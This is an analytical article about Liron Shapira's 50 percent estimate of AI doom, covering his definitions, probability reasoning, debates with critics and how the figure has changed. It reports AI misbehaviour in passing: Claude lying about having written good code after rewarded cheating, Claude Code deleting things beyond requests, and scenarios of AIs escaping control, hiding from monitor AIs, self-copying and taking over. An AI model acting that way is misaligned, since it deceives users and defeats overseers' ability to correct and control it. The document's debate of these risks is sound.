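# Liron Shapira's 50 percent estimate of AI doom

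## What the 50 percent figure refers to

Liron Shapira is a software entrepreneur and the host of *Doom Debates*, a YouTube show and podcast on whether artificial intelligence will destroy humanity's future. He puts the chance that it will at about 50 percent. People who discuss the danger call such an estimate a "P(doom)", short for "probability of doom", but they differ on whether it covers only human extinction and on how soon the event must happen. Shapira explains his figure most fully in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a June 2026 interview with Peter Clarke of the podcast Team Futurism.

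### The host and the show

Shapira studied computer science, founded several small startups and runs Relationship Hero, a relationship coaching company. At college he came across the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that an AI much more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. Shapira has held the same view since about 2007, and he told Clarke that he agrees with Yudkowsky "on just about everything of import".

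The show began in mid-2024. In a February 2026 talk, *Why I Started Doom Debates*, Shapira described what led him to start it. He had argued with AI optimists on Twitter and led chants at protests for Pause AI, a group that wants AI development halted. He had also debated the hacker George Hotz in a live audio session, after which some listeners said he had done better against Hotz than Yudkowsky had. Finally, he was irritated by podcasts on which prominent people dismissed the danger and the host agreed. He first planned a weekly video version of his Twitter arguments with anyone willing to appear. According to his online list of 2024 episodes, his first opponents were little known, but he soon debated the economist Robin Hanson. The list also includes question-and-answer sessions and "Liron Reacts" episodes, in which he responds to somebody's published remarks without that person present.

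One or two episodes now come out each week. Shapira looks for well-informed guests, asks why their estimate is not at least 50 percent, and tries to change their minds. Robot voices sing the show's regular question, "What's your P(doom)?", and the guest answers. In one live episode, *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, from the LessOnline conference in June 2026, attendees took turns challenging Shapira while the audience voted on when to bring in the next challenger.

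In the February talk, Shapira said the show aims to raise awareness of the risk and the level of debate about it. The mission on the show's 2026 fundraising page, *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, is to "lower P(Doom)". Here the phrase refers to the danger itself, which Shapira hopes to reduce by getting more people to take it seriously. It can mislead a newcomer, because with most guests he is trying to raise their stated estimate.

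### A probability for something that has never happened

Shapira's 50 percent is a subjective probability, a degree of belief written as a number. Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can find the chance of it by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Bets give the number a practical meaning. Someone who puts the chance of an event at 50 percent should be equally willing to take either side of an even-money bet on it. Someone who puts it at 10 percent should want at least nine dollars in winnings for each dollar bet on the event happening.

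A person with a probability estimate can use Bayes' rule to revise it, multiplying the old odds by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, who saw evidence three times as likely in a world headed for doom would move to 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

To explain this to Clarke, Shapira pointed to prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet on events without precedent. If a contract pays one dollar when an event happens, a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30 percent. Some bettors are good at this and others are not, which Shapira takes to show that estimating the chance of a one-off event is a real skill. He thinks people should also apply that skill to the survival of humanity.

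Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast Increments, rejected this in *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024), a debate on Shapira's show. Chugg would accept a probability for an asteroid strike, because astronomers have counts of asteroids and physical models of their behaviour, but he saw no comparable basis for a probability of nuclear war. Shapira answered that on Manifold, another prediction market, events given a 70 percent chance had happened about 68 percent of the time. Masrani replied that such accuracy holds only for questions that resolve within five years, perhaps within one, and that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock calls predictions beyond ten years a fool's errand.

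Shapira took this reply as a large concession, since even a forecast made a month before Russia invaded Ukraine was not based on a table of past cases. He has a point, because probabilities for unique events can't be meaningless if the events happen about as often as the probabilities imply. But Manifold's record gives much less support to his own estimate. The record is for the market as a whole, and Shapira acknowledged in the debate that no single user is as consistently calibrated. His estimate is also tied to 2050, which was 24 years away when he spoke to Clarke.

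### What counts as doom

Clarke asked whether "50 percent by 2050" meant that everyone would be dead, or perhaps 95 percent of people. Shapira answered that he is 50 percent confident that by 2050 more than 99 percent of all future value "will be permanently foreclosed to us". By value he means the good things that a growing civilization might be expected to bring, such as more people living happier lives, new knowledge, art and love. Extinction is the most obvious way to lose all that, but an outcome could still count as doom if a few people survived. The date refers to when the future value becomes impossible to recover, so 2050 could count as doom even with billions of people still alive, if AI had permanently escaped human control and the rest was only a matter of time.

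He then offered a definition he thought might be "cleaner", which is that the future will hold less value than the present. The two definitions are far apart, though they sound alike. Shapira said that naively extending the economic growth of the last couple of centuries would make the future worth a quadrillion times the present. If so, a future that lost 99 percent of that value would still be worth ten trillion times the present. That future would be on the border of doom under the first definition but nowhere near it under the second.

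Shapira's wording can be even looser on air. In *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End* (2026), the political streamer Steven Bonnell, known as Destiny, asked him what the question covered. Shapira called doom "a variable definition" and suggested thinking of it roughly as permanently extinguishing humanity's future. Destiny also asked about the timeframe and whether only AI counted. Shapira let him include other causes, and a twenty-year period came up only later in the conversation. Liam Robins, who debated Shapira at the Manifest conference, states the claim more briefly in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), as a roughly 50 percent chance that AI will "kill all of humanity within our lifetimes".

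Four imagined outcomes show where these wordings part.

| Outcome | More than 99% of future value lost | Less value than the present | Humanity's future extinguished | All humans killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A few thousand people live on for good as an AI's captives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI takes the rest of the universe and leaves people a thriving Earth | Yes | No | Arguable | No |
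| A disaster kills 95% of people and the survivors rebuild fully | No | No, once they recover | No | No |

Shapira can give 50 percent on both of his definitions only if he thinks futures like the thriving Earth are very unlikely, because otherwise the first definition would produce a higher figure. He does seem to think so. In a December 2023 interview with Theo Jaffee, which Shapira republished as *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, he said his main expectation was that humans "all get swept away". The choice of definition therefore barely changes his own figure, though it could change a guest's a good deal.

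The two versions also cover different periods. An AI takeover in 2060 would happen within many people's lifetimes, so it would count under Robins's version, but it would be too late to count under Shapira's.

The figure excludes nuclear war, which Shapira rates separately at about a 1 percent chance per year of a catastrophe that throws humanity back to the Stone Age. It includes the chance that people prevent an AI disaster. When Shapira listed for Jaffee the scenarios behind his number, one was a world that "gets its act together" and coordinates to stop AI. Someone could therefore share his 50 percent estimate while believing that superintelligence, AI far better than humans at bringing about the outcomes it aims for, would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it. They would only need to think there is a 50 percent chance that nobody will build it within the period the estimate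 covers.

### The nearer dates

Shapira also gave Clarke two shorter-range estimates. He put the chance of AI doom at 10 percent within the next year, "maybe two years", and linked this to a foom, a very fast rise in capability driven by AI improving itself. He gave a 40 percent chance that by the early 2030s an AI beyond anyone's control would kill everyone or deprive humanity of more than 99 percent of the value it could have had by slowing down.

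These figures are running totals and shouldn't be added together, since a catastrophe in 2027 would count toward all three. Subtracting each from the next gives 10 points of risk up to about mid-2028, 30 more from then until the early 2030s, and another 10 from then until 2050. Four fifths of the risk therefore falls within roughly the next seven years.

Under Shapira's estimates, forty out of a hundred possible futures end in doom by the early 2030s, and ten more do by 2050. The sixty that get through the early 2030s therefore face a one in six chance of doom by 2050. Over about eighteen years, that is roughly 1 percent a year, the same rate that Shapira gives for nuclear war. This match is not reliable, since he was speaking in round numbers. If he had said 35 percent instead of 40 for the early 2030s, the later risk would be nearly one in four. But he deliberately places most of the risk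 early. He told Jaffee that if the decades go by without a foom, that in itself starts to undermine his assumptions.

Shapira used "foom" and "doom" almost interchangeably when he gave the 10 percent figure, but a foom need not end badly. Later in the same interview he conceded that the first self-improving AIs, if they really did serve their owners, might take over the world peacefully and set up a stable order. If some fooms end that way, a 10 percent chance of foom means a slightly lower chance of doom from foom.

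### How precise the number is

Shapira told Clarke that he has "very wide confidence intervals" and is happy to go up or down by tens of percentage points. In his February talk, he said that people could use the entire range from 10 to 90 percent.

Many listeners ask how Shapira's estimate can be both 50 percent and 10 to 90 percent. He told Jaffee that making a decision takes a single number, because calculating an action's expected result means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, which requires a specific probability rather than a range. The range describes how much the chance of doom varies across the futures he imagines. For example, if doom has a 10 percent chance in a world that coordinates to stop AI and a 90 percent chance in a world that races ahead, and the two worlds are equally likely, the average is 50 percent. These figures are only an illustration, and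 Shapira gave Jaffee no weights of this kind.

Shapira does defend the rough size of the estimate. He told Clarke that any double-digit estimate is sane, whereas 3 percent or 0.01 percent is "so indefensible". He added that he says 50 percent partly to express how overconfident the people at 0.01 percent seem to him. The reasoning goes back at least to the Jaffee interview. It starts at 0.01 percent, which most listeners will agree is too low because it leaves almost no room for the possibility that foom is real, and then raises the number until it no longer seems obviously wrong.

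Converting the probabilities to odds shows how far this argument holds. Fifty percent is odds of 1 to 1, 10 percent is 1 to 9, and 0.01 percent is 1 to 9,999. Moving from 50 percent to 10 percent takes evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of nine, while moving from 10 percent to 0.01 percent takes a factor of more than 1,100. It is therefore consistent to accept a guest's estimate of 12 percent with little concern and object strongly to one of 0.01 percent. The line at 10 percent is harder to justify. Three percent is odds of about 1 to 32, less than a factor of four below 10 percent, so it is closer to 10 percent than 10 percent is to 50. Someone who accepts 10 percent as reasonably close to 50 percent has little ground for calling 3 percent indefensible.

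The case against 0.01 percent does not single out 50 percent either, since an estimate of 20 percent would counter overconfidence just as well. To go higher than that, Shapira has to rely on his reasons for expecting AI to escape control, which also do not yield a number by calculation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Shapira would probably object to the word "wild", but no model or formula produces his 50 percent, and he says 48 or 52 would have done just as well.

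## The argument behind the figure

Shapira divides his argument into two questions, whether AI can doom humanity and, if it can, whether it will. He told the science educator Justin Helps that this is the core distinction in his case. Destiny agreed almost at once that AI can doom humanity, so Shapira spent most of their conversation on whether AI would turn on people and whether anyone would stop it in time.

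### Whether AI could do it

Shapira's case that AI could cause doom starts from the human brain. In *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, he argued that people can keep tigers in zoos, even though tigers are stronger and faster, because the human brain excels at "outcome steering". This means starting from a wanted result, such as a building or a profit, and working back to the actions that would produce it. Chess programs already do this better than any person, though only on the chessboard. Shapira expects machines eventually to do it better in the physical world too, because he sees no sign that the brain is near the limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts and its cells must also keep themselves alive, while an engineer could supply a machine with 20 megawatts.

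One participant objected that a lone human in a cage with a tiger would lose to the tiger, and that people dominate other animals because they have cooperated for thousands of years. Copies of an AI could also cooperate, which weakens the objection. But human power also depends on factories, laboratories and armies, and a new AI would start with none of its own.

### Superintelligence is coming soon

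In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?* at LessOnline, Shapira (2026) argued that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that nobody will align the first superintelligences (make them pursue what their makers or humanity want), and that even aligned ones would create a lethal balance of power. He used "godlike" to mean as astonishing to people today as the civilization of 2046 would be to someone from the year zero. "Soon" meant within about ten years, though he would still call 2050 pretty soon.

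An attendee named Igor argued that each advance in AI takes exponentially more electricity, and that a godlike system might need more than the Earth can supply. Shapira pointed to the brain's 20 watts as evidence that far more efficient designs are possible. Igor then guessed that such a system would not arrive before 2032, a date Shapira still considered soon.

A better objection came from an attendee who expected superhuman coding agents but doubted that they would lead straight to godlike AI. Today's agents have very uneven abilities, skill at coding may not carry over to new physical science, and computing infrastructure takes time to build. Shapira hardly contested this. He claimed no more insight than professional AI forecasters, who leave five or ten years of uncertainty either way, and he saw little point in arguing over a few years. He is right about the 2050 estimate, because a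 delay of that size would still leave time for superintelligence to arrive. The same delay would weaken his 40 percent estimate of doom by the early 2030s much more.

### The first ones will not be aligned

Shapira's case begins with how companies train AI. They reward outputs they like and penalize ones they don't, and the system adjusts until it scores well. The score measures how the system behaves on the test, but nobody can see clearly what it has learned to aim for. Shapira compared it to a student who gets an A by spotting clues in the wording of the questions and never learns the subject. Testers who are in charge can catch the cheating and write a better question, but they would lose that chance if the system became more powerful than they are. He told Berlinski's group that this would end the process of trial, error and repair that engineers usually use to make a technology safe.

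An attendee named Ishan asked why anyone should expect hostility underneath the good behaviour. He said an untrained network is blank, with no leaning towards killing people or saving them, so training should leave only what the trainers put in. When Claude, Anthropic's AI model, lies about having written good code, Ishan thinks it does so because its trainers accidentally rewarded the lying.

Instead of defending the idea of hidden hostility, Shapira argued about what spreads. Five billion years ago, a lifeless planet was already a place where self-copying things would take over once they appeared. He thinks the same is true of programs that seize resources and copy themselves. Many AIs may be kind, but he thinks a few runaways would still spread quickly.

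This reply doesn't refute Ishan's point about training, but it makes the point matter less. It also requires a runaway AI to outcompete all the well-behaved ones, which would start with most of the computers and money. Another attendee, Slava, said that future systems will look like companies, with teams of agents exchanging readable messages while weaker AIs watch for trouble. Shapira agreed that such an organization would be open to inspection by default, but said that a system trying to copy itself would have a reason to stop being transparent. His evidence was that computer viruses have often spread further than their creators intended. That supports the possibility of an escape, but it is little evidence that defenders would lose, since the internet has survived every virus so far.

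Peter Clarke, who interviewed Shapira later that month, argued more hopefully that creatures value life more as they grow more intelligent, and that people already give up valuable timber to protect the spotted owl. Shapira answered with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goals. A very capable AI could take a terrible goal, compare it with the present state of the world and work to close the gap. The thesis is hard to fault as a statement of what is possible, and it means that intelligence alone cannot be relied on to make an AI kind. It does not show that training will produce terrible goals. Shapira needs his points about cheating on tests and about which AIs spread to support that claim. He allowed that some AIs might set aside a habitat for people, but he expects AIs that set nothing aside to outcompete them.

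### Why friendly chatbots do not reassure him

Shapira told Clarke that today's models are net good for users 99.99 percent of the time, but he expects this to change abruptly. Current systems stall and wait for the next instruction, and none can yet make a billion dollars without help when told to. He thinks that whatever change lets AI pursue a goal from start to finish will also make it lose this reliable helpfulness.

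He also doubts that good character will pass from one AI to the next. Suppose somebody asks Claude to write a new AI that is better at making money. Claude has no way to give the new AI its whole personality, so the new AI will have whatever traits make money. Shapira says that today's models lack "reflective stability", meaning their values would not persist if they modified themselves or built successors.

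Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks the evidence from current models deserves far more weight. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, he argues that developers will keep rewarding good behaviour in more and more environments. He writes that it would be strange if an AI were aligned until it set foot on Mars and then behaved completely differently. He also trusts extrapolating from language models more than extrapolating from chess programs or human evolution.

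Shapira bases his argument on what he calls "intellidynamics", the study of how any system that is good at steering outcomes behaves, regardless of how it was built. He models it on thermodynamics, whose laws apply to every engine. To show that such knowledge is possible, he told Clarke that as a teenager he thought nobody could know whether the prime numbers go on forever, although Euclid had proved that they do. In the same way, he says, people can know that an AI whose only goal is to copy itself will not come to value humans through reasoning.

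That conclusion is plausible, but it applies only to an AI that already has such a goal. The sharp break is a forecast about engineering, and Shapira has no proof of it comparable to Euclid's. The forecast is the most important part of his case against Adelstein, because without it the good record of current models would count as evidence about later ones.

### Aligned to whom?

Shapira's last claim at LessOnline was that solving alignment would not be enough. Here he used "aligned" to mean that an AI does what its owner wants. If many owners have superintelligent servants, he expects something like a nuclear arms race among fifty parties, where nobody can count the growing arsenals and one party is about to put up a shield, giving the others a last chance to strike.

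The attendees challenged this claim hardest. William said that the leading AI company might be a month or more ahead of most rivals, and that if its AI were both godlike and aligned, it would foresee the arms race and use the month to prevent it. He added that Shapira's own expectation of a fast foom implies one dominant AI and no race. Shapira conceded that "things look good" if an aligned AI fooms, but said his claim assumed at least five centres of power, perhaps 5,000.

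Another attendee, Marius, objected that an argument for doom can't simply assume one of its steps, and asked whether Shapira didn't think a single winner was the most likely outcome. Shapira said he hadn't thought about it and could go either way, because a rival who noticed a foom beginning might still derail it. The claim therefore covers only futures in which alignment works and no company pulls far ahead, and he softened it further later that month.

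Shapira's wider argument would still hold without the arms race. He called the claim about alignment "powerful on its own", and he offers the arms race mainly to people who think alignment will be solved. He sees two routes to doom and considers the failure of alignment much more likely.

### The Doom Train

Shapira arranges the objections to his argument as stops on a railway line he calls the Doom Train, and people get off at the objection they accept. An early stop is the belief that machines will never match the human brain, and a later one is the expectation that a brilliant AI will also be moral. Anyone who rejects every objection has no reason left to expect survival. In a debate, the train helps the host find exactly where a guest disagrees. Destiny had already rejected several objections when Shapira told him there were fifty more.

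The train is awkward for Shapira because a 50 percent estimate requires high confidence that every objection fails. If there are eleven stops, each an independent objection that would save humanity if correct, a passenger must be about 94 percent confident that each one fails, because 0.94 to the eleventh power is about 0.5. At 90 percent confidence per stop, the estimate drops to 31 percent, and at 80 percent it is under 9 percent. With fifty stops, a 50 percent estimate would require almost 99 percent confidence at each one.

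Those calculations make 50 percent look reckless, but the objections are not independent. If an AI outclasses people at everything, people may be unable either to outwit it or to switch it off. In the extreme case, where all eleven objections are right or wrong together, a 50 percent chance that each one fails leaves a 50 percent chance of doom. The result also depends on how the objections are divided. Splitting one into two, and giving each the same doubt as the original, lowers the final estimate without any new evidence about AI.

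### Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 percent

Adelstein's post includes a calculation that can be tested. The post reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the case that Shapira follows. Adelstein names five things that could prevent doom and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

| What could prevent doom | Chance that it does | Chance of doom still ahead |
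|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training by reward is enough to align them | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI proves unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

He expects near misses because he doubts that AI would go straight from harmless to world-conquering, and he cites the retreat from nuclear power after Chernobyl. For the last step, he observes that John von Neumann, perhaps the smartest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world by thinking.

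When Adelstein came on the show in February 2026, Shapira suggested that the chain might commit a "Type 2 Conjunction Fallacy", according to the notes to Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). This is usually called the multiple-stage fallacy, and it means reaching a very low probability by multiplying many steps as if they were independent and all necessary. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in whose circles Yudkowsky named the fallacy, makes the charge in more detail in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Harms compares the method to calculating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence one year at a time up to 2093, adding some caution for every year, which would make survival look hopeless. He also breaks Adelstein's hope of a shutdown into steps, in which an AI has to do something frightening and people have to notice, band together, win,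 and then keep the technology banned more or less forever.

Adelstein had answered the general objection in advance. He accepts that people can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough stages, but says they also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying the probabilities at all. He does not treat the steps as independent, because he sets each probability on the assumption that the earlier ways of avoiding doom have failed.

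Adelstein is right to multiply conditional probabilities, because that is how to find the chance that everything goes wrong. His numbers are more open to dispute. If ordinary training failed to align superintelligence, that would be a sign that alignment is hard, yet he gives better methods the same 70 percent chance of working. Lowering the chance for better methods to 30 percent raises the result from 2.6 percent to about 6 percent. He also notes that a person who knew nothing and put 50 percent on every step would get about 3 percent. That should worry him, because adding a sixth step at 50 percent would halve the answer.

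If both alignment steps in Adelstein's chain were certain to fail, it would still give only a 29 percent chance of doom, because people might shut the AI down or it might prove too weak. If each of Harms's five conditions for a successful shutdown also had an 80 percent chance, the chance of meeting all five would be about 33 percent, compared with Adelstein's 60 percent for a shutdown. The chance of doom would then be 48 percent, close to Shapira's 50. To reach similar estimates, the two men would have to agree on how governments and companies would react to a frightening accident, as well as on alignment.

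The 2.6 percent also covers only misaligned AI. Adelstein puts roughly another 8 percent on AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, which Shapira's figure includes. When both estimates include these outcomes, Adelstein's is about 10 percent and Shapira's is 50. Shapira told Destiny that what he calls the "sane zone" runs from 5 to 95 percent, a range that includes Adelstein's combined figure but not his better-known 2.6 percent.

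### Why 50 percent and not 95

Destiny asked Shapira where he gets off the Doom Train. Shapira said that he rides it to the end and, immediately afterward, that his P(doom) is 50 percent. Those answers are hard to reconcile. Someone who was 90 percent sure that superintelligence is coming, 80 percent sure that it will be misaligned, and 50 percent sure that it would be lethal even if aligned would have a P(doom) of 81 percent. Shapira has never put those numbers on his claims, but they express no more confidence than he does when he discusses them.

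Shapira shares Yudkowsky's account of how AI would go wrong but gives a lower probability of doom. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critic puts Yudkowsky's estimate of an AI takeover at more than 98 percent. When Shapira announced his July 2024 debate with Robin Hanson in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira debate AI x-risk*, he described his position as similar to Yudkowsky's but gave his P(doom) as "on the order of 50%".

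Part of the difference may be that the book's thesis, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes in full, applies only if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, while Shapira's 50 percent also allows for nobody building it. But for this alone to lower the figure from 98 percent to 50, he would need to see about a 49 percent chance that nobody does. That conflicts with his claim that superintelligence is coming soon. It also conflicts with what he told Federico, a LessOnline attendee who suggested that warnings like Shapira's would lead researchers to slow down and make AI safe. Shapira replied that humanity is "generally insane" and that he saw no sign of sanity taking over.

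Shapira gave Destiny a more hopeful answer. When people ask how humanity survives, he usually says that "we're smart enough to hit the off button", perhaps after a serious accident has scared everyone. But the accident would have to come in time. He believes a 2026 laptop could run a superintelligence if somebody found the right design, and after that, shutting down data centres would no longer be enough. Later in the conversation he said that even if he got the off switch he is campaigning for, such efficient designs would follow a few years later, and "we're still screwed". So by his own account, the off button is a weak explanation for most of the 50 percent chance he gives humanity of avoiding doom.

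The remaining explanation for his estimate is that his argument may be wrong. He told Destiny that he "might totally be wrong", and he told Berlinski's group that doom is the default outcome even though his estimate is 50 percent. Both remarks would make sense if he doubted the argument as a whole. For example, if he gave it an even chance of being sound, and put the probability of doom at 95 percent if it is and 5 percent if it isn't, his overall estimate would be 50 percent. This reading best fits his accepting every step of the argument but putting doom at only 50 percent. It is still an inference, and Shapira gives no breakdown of the futures in which people survive.

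Shapira's estimate is also far from those of more extreme pessimists. Doom Debates' *Sitemap* (2024) lists a debate with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control a superintelligence, under the heading "50% vs. 99.999% P(Doom) from AI". Expressed as odds, Yampolskiy's figure is 99,999 to 1, which is ten times as far from Shapira's even odds as the 0.01 percent that Shapira calls indefensible. Yampolskiy allows a total of one chance in 100,000 that a treaty or technical breakthrough will prevent doom or that the argument for it is mistaken, while Shapira allows one in two.

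What should change his mind depends on which of these explains the gap. If his hope rests mainly on the off button, an international treaty should lower his estimate a good deal, and alignment experiments should barely move it. If his hope rests on doubt about his own argument, the experiments should matter more.

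## How the figure has held since 2023, and whether it can be tested

Shapira has publicly put his P(doom) at 50 percent since at least October 2023. It is odd that the number hasn't moved, because AI has changed a great deal in that time, and so have some of his views about it. This is partly because he now allows ten more years for doom to happen.

### The same number with a later date

In October 2023, during *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, a live Twitter debate with the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, Shapira put his P(doom) at about 50 percent by 2040. He had no particular reason for choosing that over 10 or 90 percent, except that it felt roughly right. Two months later he gave Theo Jaffee the same number and year, adding that he might go to 60 percent by 2060, or even 70.

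Shapira gave no date when writing "on the order of 50%" in July 2024. The chapter list of a 2025 interview, Doom Debates' *Liron Debunks The Most Common “AI Won't Kill Us” Arguments*, also gave no date for its "50% Chance of AI Annihilation". The deadline was still 2040 in July 2025, when Shapira talked with the hosts of the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*. By October it was 2050, according to a summary of Doom Debates' *Eben Pagan (aka David DeAngelo) Interviews Liron* (2025). Shapira gave Peter Clarke the 2050 date again in June 2026 and didn't mention the change.

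The record is incomplete around the end of 2025. In *Doom Debates LIVE Call-In Show!* on 24 December, Shapira (2025) spent eight minutes on the question "Is My P(Doom) Lowering?", but the episode notes list the question without his answer. His estimate was 50 percent when he debated Destiny in early 2026. He also argues on X, so his interviews and episode notes don't cover everything he has said.

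The 2023 and 2026 figures are different forecasts because the deadline moved. They can be roughly compared by assuming that the risk is steady between the dates Shapira named and that "early 2030s" means 2032.

| Doom by | December 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2030s | No figure | 40% |
| 2040 | 50% | About 45% (interpolated) |
| 2050 | About 55% (interpolated) | 50% |
| 2060 | 60%, perhaps 70% | No figure |

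The estimate for any given date therefore seems to have dropped by about five points. The passage of time is enough to explain this. Someone who held the December 2023 figures and saw two and a half years pass without a catastrophe would come down to about 44 percent for 2040 and 50 percent for 2050, which are almost exactly the 2026 figures. The match is this close partly by luck, since Shapira speaks in round numbers and might have meant 70 percent for 2060. But it suggests that everything he learned about AI in those years left his overall estimate roughly unchanged.

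### How far safe years should lower it

A hypothetical example shows how slowly an estimate of this kind should fall. If someone in 2024 put the chance of doom by 2050 at 50 percent and thought the risk was the same every year, the yearly risk would be about 2.6 percent. After two years without doom, 24 of the 26 years would remain, and the estimate should be about 47 percent.

If 10 of the 50 percentage points belong to one especially dangerous period, and that period passes safely, the estimate should fall to about 44 percent. Of every 100 possible futures, 10 are ruled out, and 40 of the remaining 90 still end in doom. This resembles Shapira's position in June 2026, when he gave a 10 percent chance of disaster within a year or two.

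Both changes are much smaller than the tens of points by which Shapira says he could easily be off, so if he still says 50 percent in 2028, that will not show that he ignores evidence. The early 2030s are a better test. If they pass safely, his figures imply a one in six chance of doom between then and 2050, or odds of 1 to 5. To keep saying 50 percent, he would need new evidence of danger strong enough to multiply those odds by five.

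Survival can also be evidence that the risk was lower than somebody thought. Jaffee suggested that eighty years without a nuclear catastrophe might count against a yearly risk of 1 to 5 percent. Shapira replied that at 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through eighty years is about 44 percent, so humanity may simply have won a coin flip. He is right about 1 percent, but at 5 percent a year the chance would be under 2 percent, so the eighty years are strong evidence against the top of Jaffee's range. The AI record is far too short for this kind of argument, because even at 4 percent a year, the chance of getting through two and a half years would be 90 percent.

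### The views that changed

Shapira has changed his mind about several parts of the argument, mostly in a hopeful direction. Pope told him that alignment was "basically solved" by training models on people's ratings of their answers. Pope thinks an AI's abilities stay close to its training data, so whoever chooses the data keeps a good deal of control over what the AI becomes. He compared alignment to car suspension. A 1960s suspension would fail in a modern sports car, but engineers improved suspensions along with cars. Shapira objected that ratings stop working once people can no longer judge the answers, as when an AI proposes a DNA sequence and people have to rate whether it is safe.

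Before the debate, Shapira had said he might make a minor update but probably not a major one. Afterwards he said he had "slightly updated", because Pope had made it a little less impossible to imagine a future in which people survive. He gave no figure for the update, and his estimate in the Jaffee interview was the same as before.

Jaffee then asked about superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, who had rated AI risk low in a 2022 study. The blogger Scott Alexander had cut his estimate from 33 to 20 percent partly because of them. Shapira said he would lower his by "a few percent". He thought the forecasters had relied too heavily on past frequencies and had answered before ChatGPT made people take the subject seriously.

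Shapira made a larger concession in March 2026. He published a question session on 5 March under a title ending "Liron Updates His Views!" and returned to the subject on 25 March in *Liron’s 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC’s Datacenter Ban*. A caller named EJJ questioned instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek money and power first. EJJ said that a robot sent to Starbucks could make the road safe to cross by taking over the world and banning cars, but that putting on a construction worker's vest would be much easier.

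Shapira agreed that this describes current agents. When he asks Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to change his website, it doesn't first try to make all the money in the world. It sometimes goes too far and deletes things, but he said "we did better than what I was afraid of".

Shapira had two reasons for staying worried. He expects the next generation of AI to learn less by predicting text and more by being rewarded for results, which would make it more likely to cheat. He also worries about a runaway AI that keeps copying itself. A nuclear explosion stops when its fuel runs out, but he sees nothing comparable that would stop such an AI. EJJ suggested that a flawed measure of success might limit an AI that improves itself, because it would get better at the measure and not at the real task. Shapira did not respond to this before the call ended.

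In June, Shapira conceded to Clarke that loyal superintelligences might rule peacefully. This should lower his total estimate only slightly, because it does not affect his main route to doom.

### Stable or insensitive?

An unchanged estimate can be reasonable if good and bad news cancel out. For example, evidence that cut the odds of doom by a third, followed by evidence that raised them by half, would bring someone at 50 percent back to 50 percent. The bad news included fast progress. Shapira had told Jaffee that very slow progress would easily convince him that doom was decades off, but by March 2026 he estimated that Claude Code made him seven times as productive and said that AI was "obviously" in takeoff.

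However, Shapira did not present his estimate as a balance of this kind, and his rule for updating it makes a large drop unlikely. He told Jaffee that he lowers it a little whenever AI does something new without a foom. He would lower it a lot only if an AI became a better chief executive and general problem-solver than any human and still did not foom. He found that case hard to describe because he thinks such a system would, almost by definition, see the use of improving itself. The most reassuring evidence he can imagine would therefore arrive only after the point at which he expects disaster. He may be right about that, but it means that a steady estimate before then doesn't show that the estimate has passed a test.

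He also told Jaffee that he was more likely to move towards Eliezer Yudkowsky's much higher estimate than away from it. Someone who expects future evidence to raise an estimate on average should raise it now, so this is consistent with an estimate of 50 percent only if the less likely move, downwards, would be bigger. For example, a two in three chance of rising to 60 percent and a one in three chance of falling to 30 percent average out at 50. Shapira did not defend his estimate this way. He acknowledged a rationalist principle that he should "update all the way" and said he wasn't comfortable doing so yet.

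Shapira's 50 percent is most likely a rounded summary that he does not recalculate after each conversation. If he lowered his estimate by a few points because of Pope and a few more because of the superforecasters, rounding would hide the difference. Rounding is sensible for such an uncertain number, but it means we can't tell from the unchanged figure whether his estimate has changed.

### Whether the number means anything

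Some critics think a P(doom) figure doesn't measure anything that could stay constant. Jaffee mentioned the physicist David Deutsch, whose method for arriving at a P(doom) was simply to pick a number between zero and one that wasn't too close to either end. Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg made the case at length in *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that a theory becomes trustworthy by surviving serious attempts to refute it, and that more favourable evidence does not make it more probable.

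No outcome could refute "50 percent by 2050". Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 50 percent is the only one that scores the same, 0.25, either way. Pope told Shapira that his own P(doom) was 4 percent, which would score 0.0016 if there were no doom and 0.92 if there were. If doom means extinction, nobody could calculate the scores after it happened.

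But a forecast can be meaningful even if its outcome reveals little about how good it was. Shapira replied to Masrani and Chugg that prediction markets assign useful probabilities to one-off events. He also gives figures for dates before 2050, which imply how much he should change his mind if those dates pass safely. Popper's objection has more force against a number given without dates, such as the one Shapira gave in July 2024.

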